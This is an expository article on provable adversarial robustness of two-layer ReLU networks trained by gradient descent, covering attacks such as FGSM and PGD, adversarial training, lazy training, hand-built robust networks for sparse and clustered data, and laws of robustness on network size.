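# Provable adversarial robustness of two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent

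## What does it mean to prove that a trained network is robust?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it after labeling the original correctly. The usual examples are images, where the change to the pixels can be too faint for a person to notice. A classifier is adversarially robust if it resists every such change up to a stated size. Engineers mostly measure robustness by attacking a network and counting the failures. Since about 2020, theorists have also proved results about it, many of them for networks with a single hidden layer, trained by gradient descent to sort inputs into two classes. These networks are among the simplest that show the problem. Such a theorem assumes a particular data distribution and training procedure, then bounds the trained network's accuracy under all perturbations up to the allowed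 size.

### The network and its training

An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers and its label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. A two-layer ReLU network of width $m$ computes

$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

and the sign of $f_\theta(x)$ is the predicted label. Each term of the sum is a neuron with a weight vector $w_j$, a bias $b_j$ and an output weight $v_j$, and $\theta$ stands for all of these together. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function $\max(0,z)$. A neuron whose weighted input plus bias is negative outputs zero and has no influence on the prediction at that input. Many theorems hold the output weights fixed and train only the hidden layer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, for instance, give half the neurons one positive output weight and the other half its negative.

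Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one here is the logistic loss $\ell(q)=\log(1+e^{-q})$, where $q=y f_\theta(x)$ is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The loss is 0.69 at $q=0$ and about 0.007 at $q=5$, and it never reaches zero, so gradient descent always has something to gain by making a correct output larger. With $n$ training examples the total is $L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell(y_i f_\theta(x_i))$, and one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is

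$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)}).$$

Clean training means running this on the original, unperturbed examples.

Gradient flow is the smooth path, $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$, that gradient descent approaches as the step size shrinks to zero. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) uses a generalized derivative, the Clarke subdifferential. Gradient flow is easier to analyse than gradient descent, but it has no step count, so a theorem about where the flow ends up can leave open how many steps a computer would need to get close.

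### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and a worked case

Clean accuracy is the probability that a fresh example from the data source gets the right label. Robust accuracy at radius $r$ is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,\operatorname{sign} f_\theta(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le r\,\big].$$

Because "for every" is inside the probability, an example counts as a success only if no allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify it. The norm determines which perturbations are allowed. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an $\ell_\infty$ ball permits a small change to all coordinates at once.

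For a linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ the robust radius of a point has an exact formula. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $w\cdot\delta$. Among perturbations of a given length, the one pointing straight along $w$ (or against it) changes the output most, by $\|w\|_2$ per unit of length. The smallest perturbation that brings the output to zero, beyond which the label flips, therefore has length

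$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the best perturbation shifts each coordinate by the same amount in the direction of its weight's sign, so the denominator becomes $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Take $d=10{,}000$, let every weight be $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and let every input coordinate be $+1$ or $-1$, unrelated to the weights. Then $\|w\|_2=1$, $\|w\|_1=100$, the input has length 100, and the output is typically about 1 in absolute value. For an output of size 1, the $\ell_2$ radius is $1/1=1$, a hundredth of the input's length. The $\ell_\infty$ radius is $1/100$, so changing every coordinate by one per cent is enough to flip the label. Each change moves the output by only 0.0001, but all 10,000 move it in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and move the output by about 0.01.

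Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this adding-up as the main cause of adversarial examples, when a common guess was that neural networks were too nonlinear. They trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the worst direction. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. The argument is rigorous for linear models, but applying it to a ReLU network, which is only piecewise linear, relies on the hypothesis that the linear pieces are large enough.

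### Attacks, and what they fail to prove

A ReLU network has no such simple formula for its robust radius, because its decision boundary bends. An attack is an algorithm that looks for a harmful perturbation. The fast gradient method (FGM) treats the network as linear around $x$ and takes one step of the full allowed size:

$$x'=x-r\,y\,\frac{\nabla_x f(x)}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2}\quad(\ell_2),\qquad x'=x-r\,y\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x f(x))\quad(\ell_\infty).$$

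The $\ell_\infty$ version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and his co-authors. For a linear classifier both versions are exact. The PGD attack, projected gradient descent on the input, repeats smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(s+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(s)}-\alpha\,y\,g^{(s)}\big),$$

where $g^{(s)}$ is the normalized gradient or its sign, and $\Pi$ moves any point that has left the allowed ball around $x$ back to the nearest point inside it.

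Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \ell\big(y f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

In practice one perturbs each example against the current network, takes a gradient step on the perturbed examples, and repeats.

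If we knew the inner maximum exactly, a small value would guarantee robustness. With the logistic loss, any example that some allowed perturbation can break has a maximum loss of at least $\log 2\approx 0.69$, so an average of 0.007 means that at most about 1% of examples can be broken. But an attack returns only one perturbation per example, and the loss there is a lower bound on the maximum. A guarantee needs an upper bound, so a low loss under the attack implies nothing about perturbations it did not try.

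A one-dimensional example shows how a network can withstand gradient-based attacks at a point without being robust there. Let $f(x)=1-10\max(0,x-0.5)$, where the constant 1 comes from a neuron with zero input weight. At $x=0$ with label $+1$, the output is right and the gradient is exactly zero, because the second neuron is off. FGM therefore has no direction to move in, and PGD started from $x$ does not move. Yet $f(0.7)=-1$, so the network is not robust at $x=0$ with radius 1. Restarting PGD from random places would soon find the flaw in one dimension, but this is not guaranteed in high dimension. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search would find little more, though they granted that isolated worse points could still exist.

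The failure also happens in practice. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which a deep network trained against one-step FGSM perturbations becomes very accurate on them, sometimes more accurate than on clean images, while its accuracy against PGD falls to nearly 0%. One such network, trained against steps of 8/255, stayed accurate for FGSM steps of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply for steps of 2/255. It had learned to resist perturbations close to the size used in training but remained vulnerable to smaller ones. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports the same collapse for a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on Caltech256.

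*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) distinguishes robust error, over all perturbations in the ball, from "empirical" robust error, against one specified attack algorithm. Any attack, however strong, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a certificate as a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction at a given point. Each certificate applies to only one trained network and one input. Theorems about training are meant to cover robust accuracy for nearly every run of a procedure on nearly every sample from a data source, but they require a data source simple enough to specify mathematically.

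### Lazy training and feature learning

Most proofs about gradient descent on these networks belong to one of two regimes. In the lazy regime the weights stay so close to their initial values $\theta_0$ that

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

throughout training. The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$, so training amounts to fitting a linear model on fixed features of the input, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the table of inner products between those features. Very wide networks often behave this way, but Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the effect to scale: if the output responds strongly enough to the weights, tiny movements suffice to fit the labels. They produced it in a two-layer ReLU network simply by enlarging the random initial weights. In the feature-learning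 (or "rich") regime the weight vectors turn towards directions present in the data, and the linear approximation breaks down. The initialization scale, the learning rate and the width together decide which regime a very wide network is in, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, explain. A theorem from one regime does not carry over to the other, and the regime is often the first thing to check when two results on robustness seem to clash.

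### How to read the bounds

Nearly all the results are asymptotic. A quantity is $O(g)$ if it is at most a constant times $g$ once $d$ is large enough, $\Omega(g)$ if it is at least a constant times $g$, and $\Theta(g)$ if both hold. It is $o(g)$ if its ratio to $g$ shrinks to zero. A tilde, as in $\tilde O$, also hides logarithmic factors. "With high probability" usually means the chance of failure tends to zero as $d$ grows. This probability is over the random draw of the training examples, the initial weights or both.

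The notation leaves out the constants and how large $d$ must be before the statement applies, and these omissions sometimes matter a great deal. Allen-Zhu and Li include factors of $\log\log\log d$ in their set-up so that they eventually exceed any constant. At $d$ = one million, the factor is still below 1, and it reaches 2 only when $d$ has about 700 digits. The theorem is still true, but we can't get a number from it for an image of 784 pixels.

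Papers also scale their inputs differently, so their perturbation norms can't be compared directly. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) use inputs of norm 1 and find label-flipping perturbations of norm $O(1/\sqrt d)$. Vardi and his co-authors use inputs of norm $\sqrt d$ and, for about $d$ nearly orthogonal training examples, find perturbations of norm $O(1)$. Divided by the norm of the input, both are $O(1/\sqrt d)$, as in the linear example. At $d=10{,}000$, this is about 1%, up to the hidden constant.

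Robustness radii are most safely compared as fractions of the input norm, because papers scale their inputs differently. Allen-Zhu and Li work with inputs whose norm is of constant order, while Li and colleagues place their cluster centres at norm $\sqrt d$ and add noise of about the same length. If a classifier predicts both labels on training inputs of norm $\sqrt d$, its radius is at most of order $\sqrt d$, since any two inputs lie within $2\sqrt d$ of each other and moving one input to another with the opposite predicted label flips the sign. The best possible radius is therefore a constant fraction of the input norm. An $\ell_\infty$ radius is compared with the typical size of one coordinate, and a change of $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate has $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

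### Existence, training and cost

"Can a two-layer network be robust?" combines three questions: whether a robust network exists, whether training finds it, and how many examples, neurons and steps training needs. Goodfellow and his co-authors distinguished the first two. A wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate essentially any function, including robust ones, but this gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find one. Vardi and his co-authors later proved that training can fail to find a robust network even when one exists. On their data, a robust two-layer network fits every training example, but gradient flow, once it classifies the examples correctly, still converges to a fragile network.

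Computing time can prevent robust learning even where a robust classifier exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples suffice to find one with unlimited computing time. They also built a task that a linear classifier learns efficiently in the clean sense, but that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly if it has access to the data only through statistical averages (the "statistical query" model). Their result is about learning in general, not ReLU networks in particular.

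The smallest example of a steep cost has two neurons and two training points. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, put a point with label $-1$ at $x=-1$ and a point with label $+1$ at $x=1$, and trained $\max(0,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,w_2x+b_2)$ with an exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss for large outputs. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. Once both points are on the right side, gradient flow converges to it, and so does gradient descent with small enough steps. But late in training the boundary sits at

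$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2},$$

where the numerator settles to a constant that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows only like $\ln t$ after $t$ steps. For almost every initialization the distance to the best boundary therefore shrinks like $1/\ln t$. Halving it means squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion.

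## Do robust two-layer networks exist, and how large must they be?

Robust two-layer ReLU networks exist for the two kinds of synthetic data used in most theorems about trained networks, and one can write out their weights by hand. So if training on these data produces a non-robust network, a lack of robust networks can't be the reason.

### Sparse coding data

Allen-Zhu and Li draw their inputs from a sparse coding model, a common way to describe images, text and speech as combinations of a few elements from a large stock. The stock, or dictionary, consists of $d$ vectors $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of length 1, all at right angles to each other. They form the columns of a matrix $M$, and an input is

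$$x=Mz+\xi,$$

where $z$ is a hidden list of $d$ coefficients, most of them zero, and $\xi$ is noise. The coefficients are independent and symmetric around zero. About $k$ of them are nonzero in a typical input, with absolute values between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1, which keeps the length of $Mz$ at constant order. The label is

$$y=\operatorname{sign}(w^*\cdot z),$$

where $w^*$ is a fixed vector whose entries all have constant order, so every dictionary vector matters about equally. The model requires $k\le d^{0.499}$.

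In the main text, Allen-Zhu and Li state their $\ell_2$ training theorems for $k=d^{0.36}$. When $d=10{,}000$, $k$ is about 27, so an input mixes roughly 27 of the 10,000 dictionary vectors, typically with coefficients around $1/\sqrt{27}\approx0.19$.

Without noise, a linear classifier gets every label right, since $(Mw^*)\cdot x=w^*\cdot z$. Its output is of order 1, because it is the sum of about $k$ terms of size $1/\sqrt k$ with random signs. But the weight vector $Mw^*$ has length of order $\sqrt d$, so by the exact formula for linear classifiers the robust radius is of order $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 in the example. As before, the radius is this small because tiny shifts to all 10,000 coefficients add up. Allen-Zhu and Li state that no linear classifier can resist perturbations of this order. Noise adds up across the 10,000 directions in the same way, and if $\xi$ is a large enough multiple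 of the signal, linear classifiers lose their clean accuracy too.

A robust classifier has to ignore small coefficients. For each dictionary vector, compute $t=M_i\cdot x$, which is $z_i$ plus a little noise, and treat it as zero unless it is large enough to be a real signal. Four ReLU neurons can do this. With $b=1/(2\sqrt k)$, the function

$$\varphi(t)=2\max(0,t-b)-\max(0,t-2b)-2\max(0,-t-b)+\max(0,-t-2b)$$

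is 0 whenever $|t|\le b$ and equals $t$ whenever $|t|\ge 2b$. The two-layer network $f(x)=\sum_i w^*_i\,\varphi(M_i\cdot x)$ has $4d$ neurons, and on noise-free data it reproduces $w^*\cdot z$ exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li's own version has two neurons per dictionary vector and shrinks each surviving coefficient by $b$.

Suppose the input is perturbed by some $\delta$ of length $r<b$. No single component of $\delta$ is longer than $r$, so no zero coefficient can cross the threshold. The neurons for the roughly $d-k$ absent dictionary vectors therefore stay off, and only changes to the $k$ active coefficients affect the output. Since $\varphi$ never has slope above 2, the output moves by at most a constant times $\sum_{i\ \text{active}}|\delta_i|$, where $\delta_i$ is the component of $\delta$ along $M_i$. This sum is at most $\sqrt k\,r$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so moving an output of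 constant order to zero takes $r$ of order $1/\sqrt k$. Ignoring constants, that is 0.19 in the example, compared with 0.01 for the linear classifier. Allen-Zhu and Li describe $1/\sqrt k$ as the best order that any classifier could reach on this data.

The thresholds also remove Gaussian noise, which contributes only about $1/\sqrt d$ along each dictionary vector. The model allows additional noise spikes of up to $1/k^{0.501}$ along single dictionary vectors. Spikes of that size fall below the threshold $1/(2\sqrt k)$ only when $k$ exceeds $2^{1000}$, so for realistic $k$ the construction requires smaller spikes than the theorem allows.

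### Clustered data

The cluster model has $K$ nearly orthogonal centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, each with a fixed label. Each data point is a randomly chosen centre plus Gaussian noise, and has that centre's label. Li, Pan and colleagues give the centres length $\sqrt d$ and the noise about the same length.

The robust network for such data comes from a proof that Vardi and colleagues gave for individual training points. Take $n$ points of length $\sqrt d$ with labels $\pm1$, and suppose that $|x_i\cdot x_j|\le c\,d$ for every pair, where $c<1$ is a constant. Then a two-layer ReLU network of width $n$ classifies all of them correctly, and flipping its prediction at any of them takes a perturbation longer than $\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$. The construction has one neuron per example:

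$$w_j=\frac{2x_j}{(1-c)\,d},\qquad b_j=-\frac{1+c}{1-c},\qquad v_j=y_j.$$

At its own example, neuron $j$ has weighted input plus bias $\frac{2}{1-c}-\frac{1+c}{1-c}=1$. At any other example, this value is at most $\frac{2c}{1-c}-\frac{1+c}{1-c}=-1$. Exactly one neuron is therefore on at each training point, and the network outputs that point's label. A perturbation $\delta$ changes each neuron's value by at most $\|w_j\|\,\|\delta\|=\frac{2\|\delta\|}{(1-c)\sqrt d}$, which is at most $1/2$ when $\|\delta\|\le\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$. The point's own neuron then still has a value of at least $1/2$ and the others are at most $-1/2$, so the sign of the output is unchanged.

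The condition on the inner products is mild. If the points are uniform on the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ and their number is at most a fixed power of $d$, then with high probability every inner product is below $d/2$, which gives a radius of $\sqrt d/8$. For orthogonal points the radius is $\sqrt d/4$, or 25 at $d=10{,}000$, where the inputs have length 100. Two orthogonal points are then 141 apart, so if their labels differ, no classifier could guarantee a radius of more than about 71 at both, which is less than three times the radius this simple construction achieves.

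Vardi and colleagues state the theorem for training points, but if we build the network from the $K$ centres, nearly the same calculation covers new examples. The noise has the same norm as the centre, but its direction is random, so its component along any centre is small. With orthogonal centres and $d=10{,}000$, the noise changes a neuron's weighted input by about $2/\sqrt d=0.02$, compared with gaps of size 1. So $K$ neurons give nearly perfect robust accuracy on new examples at a radius close to $\sqrt d/4$, and $K$ does not have to grow with the number of examples.

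### Why simpler models fail on sparse data

The network for sparse coding data relies on neurons whose output is exactly zero for small signals. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that several families of models without this ability fail, no matter which algorithm chooses their weights. They used the easiest version of the data, with no noise and $M$ equal to the identity, so that $x=z$ and a linear classifier has perfect clean accuracy. Their main target was the neural tangent kernel of their own network, the linear model that describes it in the lazy regime. Its functions have the form

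$$p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m (v_i\cdot x)\,g_i(w_i\cdot x),$$

where the $w_i$ are random Gaussian vectors that stay fixed, each $g_i$ is a fixed (smoothed) on-off switch, and only the vectors $v_i$ are free.

If the width $m$ is at most some fixed power of $d$, then there is a small constant $c>0$ such that, with high probability over the random $w_i$, every choice of the $v_i$ has robust error at least $\frac{1-o(1)}{2}$ against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $\tau=d^{-c}$, which is about as bad as coin flips or worse. The same bound holds for polynomials of any constant degree, including linear classifiers. The theorem in the main text gives the sparsity as $k=1/d^c$, but this is a misprint, since $k$ would be less than one. In the appendix version, $k$ ranges from $d^{c/100}$ to $d^{1/2-c/100}$, and at the lower end $\tau=1/k^{100}$. The thresholded network tolerates $\ell_\infty$ changes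 of order $1/k$, a far larger radius, because only $k$ coordinates respond and each moves by at most $\tau$.

The argument uses a symmetry in the data, where $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely inputs and have opposite labels. Against a linear classifier, the attacker adds the worst-case $\ell_\infty$ perturbation $\delta$, which shifts every coordinate by $\tau$ and the output by about $\tau d$. The input itself contributes only about 1 to the output, so when $\tau d$ is much larger than 1, $z+\delta$ and $-z+\delta$ receive the same label, and one of the two must be wrong. This attack fails against the thresholded network because every coordinate of $\delta$ is below the threshold, so the network's output at $\delta$ alone is zero.

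Extending this to the kernel takes three steps. The attacker first mixes random noise into the perturbation, which uses up half the allowed radius. The noise smooths out the on-off switches, so $p$ becomes, up to a negligible remainder, a polynomial of constant degree. Next, the attacker picks a dense $\delta$ at which some part of this polynomial is as large as possible. The third step considers about $\sqrt d$ typical inputs that share no nonzero coordinates. Their combined effect on the polynomial near $\delta$ is limited, because otherwise they could be combined into an allowed perturbation that makes that part larger than $\delta$ does. Most of the inputs therefore have an effect too small to change the sign that $\delta$ produces, so $z$ and $-z$ again get the same label. Flatness near the origin cannot prevent this, because a polynomial that is zero on a whole interval is zero everywhere.

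The bound applies only at very large $d$ and gives no usable number for realistic inputs. For width $d^C$ with $C>1$, the proof needs $\tau^{100000(C+1)}\ge 1/d$. At $d=10{,}000$ this forces $\tau$ above 0.9999, while typical nonzero coefficients are around 0.19. An attacker allowed perturbations that large could defeat any classifier. But the bound does show one way training can fail even when a robust network exists. If a network's weights barely move during training, so that the kernel describes it well, even adversarial training cannot make it robust on this data at the bound's radius.

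### The size needed to fit a training set smoothly

The hand-built networks are wide, with several neurons per dictionary vector or one per example. Work on the "law of robustness" studies whether narrower networks could also be robust. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. If a network outputs $+1$ or $-1$ at a training point, then no perturbation shorter than $1/L$ can flip its prediction there. When $L$ is large, this guarantee covers only small perturbations, but adversarial examples need not exist near the training points, since the network may be steep only far from the data.

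Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured how $L$ must depend on width. Place $n$ inputs at random on the unit sphere and choose their labels by coin flips. Then, with high probability, every two-layer network of width $m$ that fits all the labels should satisfy

$$L\ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\frac nm}.$$

Suppose that $n$ is a million and $d$ is 10,000. About $n/d=100$ neurons are enough to fit the labels, up to a constant, but the conjecture puts $L$ at 100 or so for such a network. Bringing $L$ down to constant order would take about a million neurons, one for each example. With that many, a smooth fit is easy:

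$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n 10\,y_i\max(0,\;x_i\cdot x-0.9).$$

Each neuron is active only in a small cap around its own example, the caps don't overlap, and the function has Lipschitz constant at most 10 on the sphere. The network for separated points uses the same idea. If the conjecture is right, no construction can do much better for uniformly random labels.

The 2020 paper proved only parts of the conjecture. For networks without biases, it proved the bound with $L$ replaced by a cruder quantity, the product of the norms of the two layers. It also proved the bound when $n$ is about $d$, and for polynomial activations when $n$ is about $d$ raised to the polynomial's degree. The paper also tested the conjecture by training ReLU networks on 10,000 random points and recording the largest gradient among 1,000 random locations. As $d$ grew from 10 to 5,000, this gradient stayed roughly constant for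 networks with $m=n$ and grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$ for networks with $m=10n/d$. These figures are only lower bounds on $L$, because random sampling can miss the location where the gradient is largest. A few months later, *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) settled the conjecture for two-layer networks whose weights have bounded size.

The restriction on the weights was a serious one. At three layers the law fails without it: Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks with enormous weights that fit random labels far more smoothly than the law would allow. For two layers, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, removed the restriction in July 2026 at the price of a logarithm. For ReLU, or any other continuous activation made of straight pieces, and for $d\ge3$, every width-$m$ network with mean squared error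 at most $1/2$ on the coin-flip labels satisfies

$$L\ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m\,\log(C\,m\,n\,d)}}$$

with high probability, however large its weights are. In the example with 100 neurons, the logarithm is about 28 and lowers the bound from 100 to about 19, constants aside.

Earlier proofs covered the space of possible weights with a fine grid, which is impossible if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo covers the space of functions instead. Each ReLU neuron creases the function along a hyperplane. If we merge neurons that share a crease, then no other crease passes through a typical point on each one, so no other neuron can cancel the jump in slope there. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot have a jump in slope greater than $2L$, so the size of each merged neuron is bounded in terms of $L$, whatever weights the network started with. Smooth activations have no creases,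 so this argument does not apply to them.

It is still unknown whether the logarithm can be removed from the bound, or whether two-layer networks can reach $L\approx\sqrt{n/m}$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Shmalo gives a ReLU network of width $2n$ with Lipschitz constant below 5, so the bound is tight at that width up to the logarithm.

These results all concern fitting a training set with noisy labels. Shmalo's theorem requires some randomness in the labels and a training error lower than that randomness would allow on new data. Clustered data has no such noise, and $K$ neurons fit it smoothly regardless of the number of examples.

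### The size needed to resist perturbations around each training point

Robust memorization is a more direct requirement, under which the network must give the right label throughout a ball around each training example, with no condition on its slope elsewhere. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) define $\rho$, between 0 and 1, as the ball's radius divided by half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. At $\rho=1$, two balls with different labels would touch. They ask how many parameters a ReLU network needs to memorize every data set of $n$ points in this way. Without robustness, the answer is about $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, plus about $d$ for the connections to the input.

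One of their lower bounds applies directly to two-layer networks, since it limits the width of the first hidden layer. Let the data set consist of the $d$ unit coordinate vectors with one label and the origin with the other. The distance between the classes is 1, so the balls have radius $\rho/2$. If the first layer has $m<d$ neurons, there are directions in which a change to the input has no effect on any of them, and these directions form a space of dimension at least $d-m$. Averaged over the coordinate vectors, the squared distance to that space is at most $m/d$, so at least one of them lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of it. If this distance were less than $\rho$, one could pick a point in that vector's ball and a point in the origin's ball that differ only by an invisible change. The network would have to give them the same label, which is wrong for one of them. Hence

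$$m\ \ge\ \rho^2 d.$$

For general $n$, some data set requires a width of at least $\rho^2\min(n-1,d)$. With $d=10{,}000$, more than 10,000 examples and $\rho=1/2$, this lower bound is 2,500 neurons.

For the total number of parameters, Kim and colleagues find that very small balls cost nothing extra. When $\rho\le 1/(5n\sqrt d)$, about $\sqrt n$ parameters still suffice. But with a million examples in 10,000 dimensions, this means a $\rho$ of about two billionths. When $\rho$ is above $1/(5\sqrt d)$, their construction uses about $nd^2\rho^4$ parameters, while their lower bound is about

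$$\rho^2\min(n,d)\,d+\min\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\sqrt d\Big)\sqrt n.$$

At $\rho=1/2$ in the same example, these come to roughly $6\times10^{12}$ and $2.5\times10^{7}$, so the required size is uncertain by a factor of more than 100,000. The constructions use many layers, so they don't show that a two-layer network of the same size would suffice.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) had earlier shown, in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, that about $nd$ parameters are enough when $\rho$ is below $1/2$. This figure is smaller than that of Kim and colleagues, but the two are not directly comparable because the 2022 paper counts only nonzero weights, whereas Kim and colleagues count every entry of every weight matrix. On either count, robustness on a finite training set requires a number of parameters at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$.

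### The size needed for robustness on new data

Fitting a training set robustly may help little on new examples. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for noisy labels and squared loss. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits its training set perfectly, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise. Its robust training loss at radius $r$ is at most $L^2r^2$. No function can have an expected loss below $\sigma^2$ on new data, so the gap between training and test loss is at least $\sigma^2-L^2r^2$. This lower bound is larger for smoother fits. The paper then uses the gap to connect the law of robustness with robust test loss, a problem Bubeck and Sellke had left open. For arbitrary data distributions, it finds that $L$ must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$, the same order as in the existing law for such distributions. This bound is weak in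 high dimension, since $n^{1/d}$ is only about 1.001 for a million examples in 10,000 dimensions.

Robust classification can require a large network even when the labels are noise-free. Li, Jin and colleagues constructed data that a linear classifier separates perfectly but that no ReLU network of moderate size, whatever its depth, can classify robustly. Their construction starts with a grid that has $q$ points per side in the first $d-1$ dimensions, with every point's last coordinate set to $1/2$. Each of the $q^{d-1}$ points gets an arbitrary label and is shifted slightly up or down along the last coordinate according to that label. A linear classifier only has to check whether the last coordinate is above or below $1/2$. But the shift can be arbitrarily small, so an attacker can undo it. A robust classifier must therefore label the unshifted grid points correctly, and because their labels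 follow no pattern, it must in effect store them all.

With 5 points per side and $d=100$, the network must store about $10^{69}$ labels. A ReLU network with $P$ parameters can fit arbitrary labels only on a polynomial number of points in $P$ (its VC dimension), so $P$ must grow exponentially with $d$. If the classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, every network with fewer than about $(2\varepsilon)^{-(d-1)/6}$ parameters has robust error above a fixed constant. This holds even if the radius is a small fraction of $\varepsilon$ and the network may mislabel a small share of the points. In the example, the bound is about $3\times10^{11}$ parameters, ignoring constants.

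Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, state the exponential bound under a broader assumption. Their data has bounded inputs, classes more than twice the robust radius apart, and a network of polynomial size that is accurate on clean data but not robust. Some distributions of this kind defeat every ReLU network with fewer than exponentially many parameters. The grid already has all these properties, so the more informative part of their work is the comparison with the training set. Take the accurate but fragile network $f_{\text{clean}}$ and overrule it inside a ball of radius $r$ around each of the $n$ training examples:

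$$f(x)=f_{\text{clean}}(x)+\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)\,\mathbf 1\{\|x-x_i\|\le r\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside. A ReLU network can approximate this function with only about $nd$ more parameters than $f_{\text{clean}}$. The network is robust on the training set and accurate on new clean data, but vulnerable to attacks on new data. Li and Li propose that adversarial training finds such networks because they need far fewer parameters than truly robust ones, which would explain robust overfitting.

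The exponential bound is an extreme worst case, since the labels in the grid amount to a random lookup table. Sparse coding data needs only $4d$ neurons and clustered data only $K$, and both networks are robust on new examples. Real images presumably fall in between. They may need smaller networks than the worst case if they vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Li, Jin and colleagues cite earlier work that compressed the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to about 10 numbers. For data on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, they prove that the necessary network size is exponential in roughly the dimension of the surface, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, rather than in $d$. However, their upper bound covers only attacks that stay on the surface. An ordinary attack on an image can change any pixel, and most such changes leave the surface.

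## Are networks fragile before training, or when training barely moves the weights?

Before training, a two-layer ReLU network with random weights is fragile in the sense that a small perturbation of the input changes the sign of its output. If training barely moves the weights, much of this fragility can remain.

### Random weights

Suppose a network has no biases and its input $x$ has length $\sqrt d$. Each hidden weight vector $w_j$ has independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so its length is about 1. A coin flip sets each output weight $v_j$ to $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. Each $w_j\cdot x$ is then standard normal, and about half the neurons are on. Their contributions to the output have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output has variance $1/2$ and a typical size of about 0.7, whatever the dimension.

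The gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla f(x)=\sum_{j:\,w_j\cdot x>0} v_j\,w_j.$$

This sum has about $m/2$ terms of length $1/\sqrt m$ in random directions, so its length is also about 0.7. Without biases, $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$. The output is only about 0.7 because the gradient is almost at right angles to the input. If the gradient pointed along $x$, the output would be the product of their lengths, about 70 at $d=10{,}000$. If the network were linear around $x$, its robust radius would be $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|\approx 1$, or 1% of the input's length, as for the linear classifier with 10,000 small weights.

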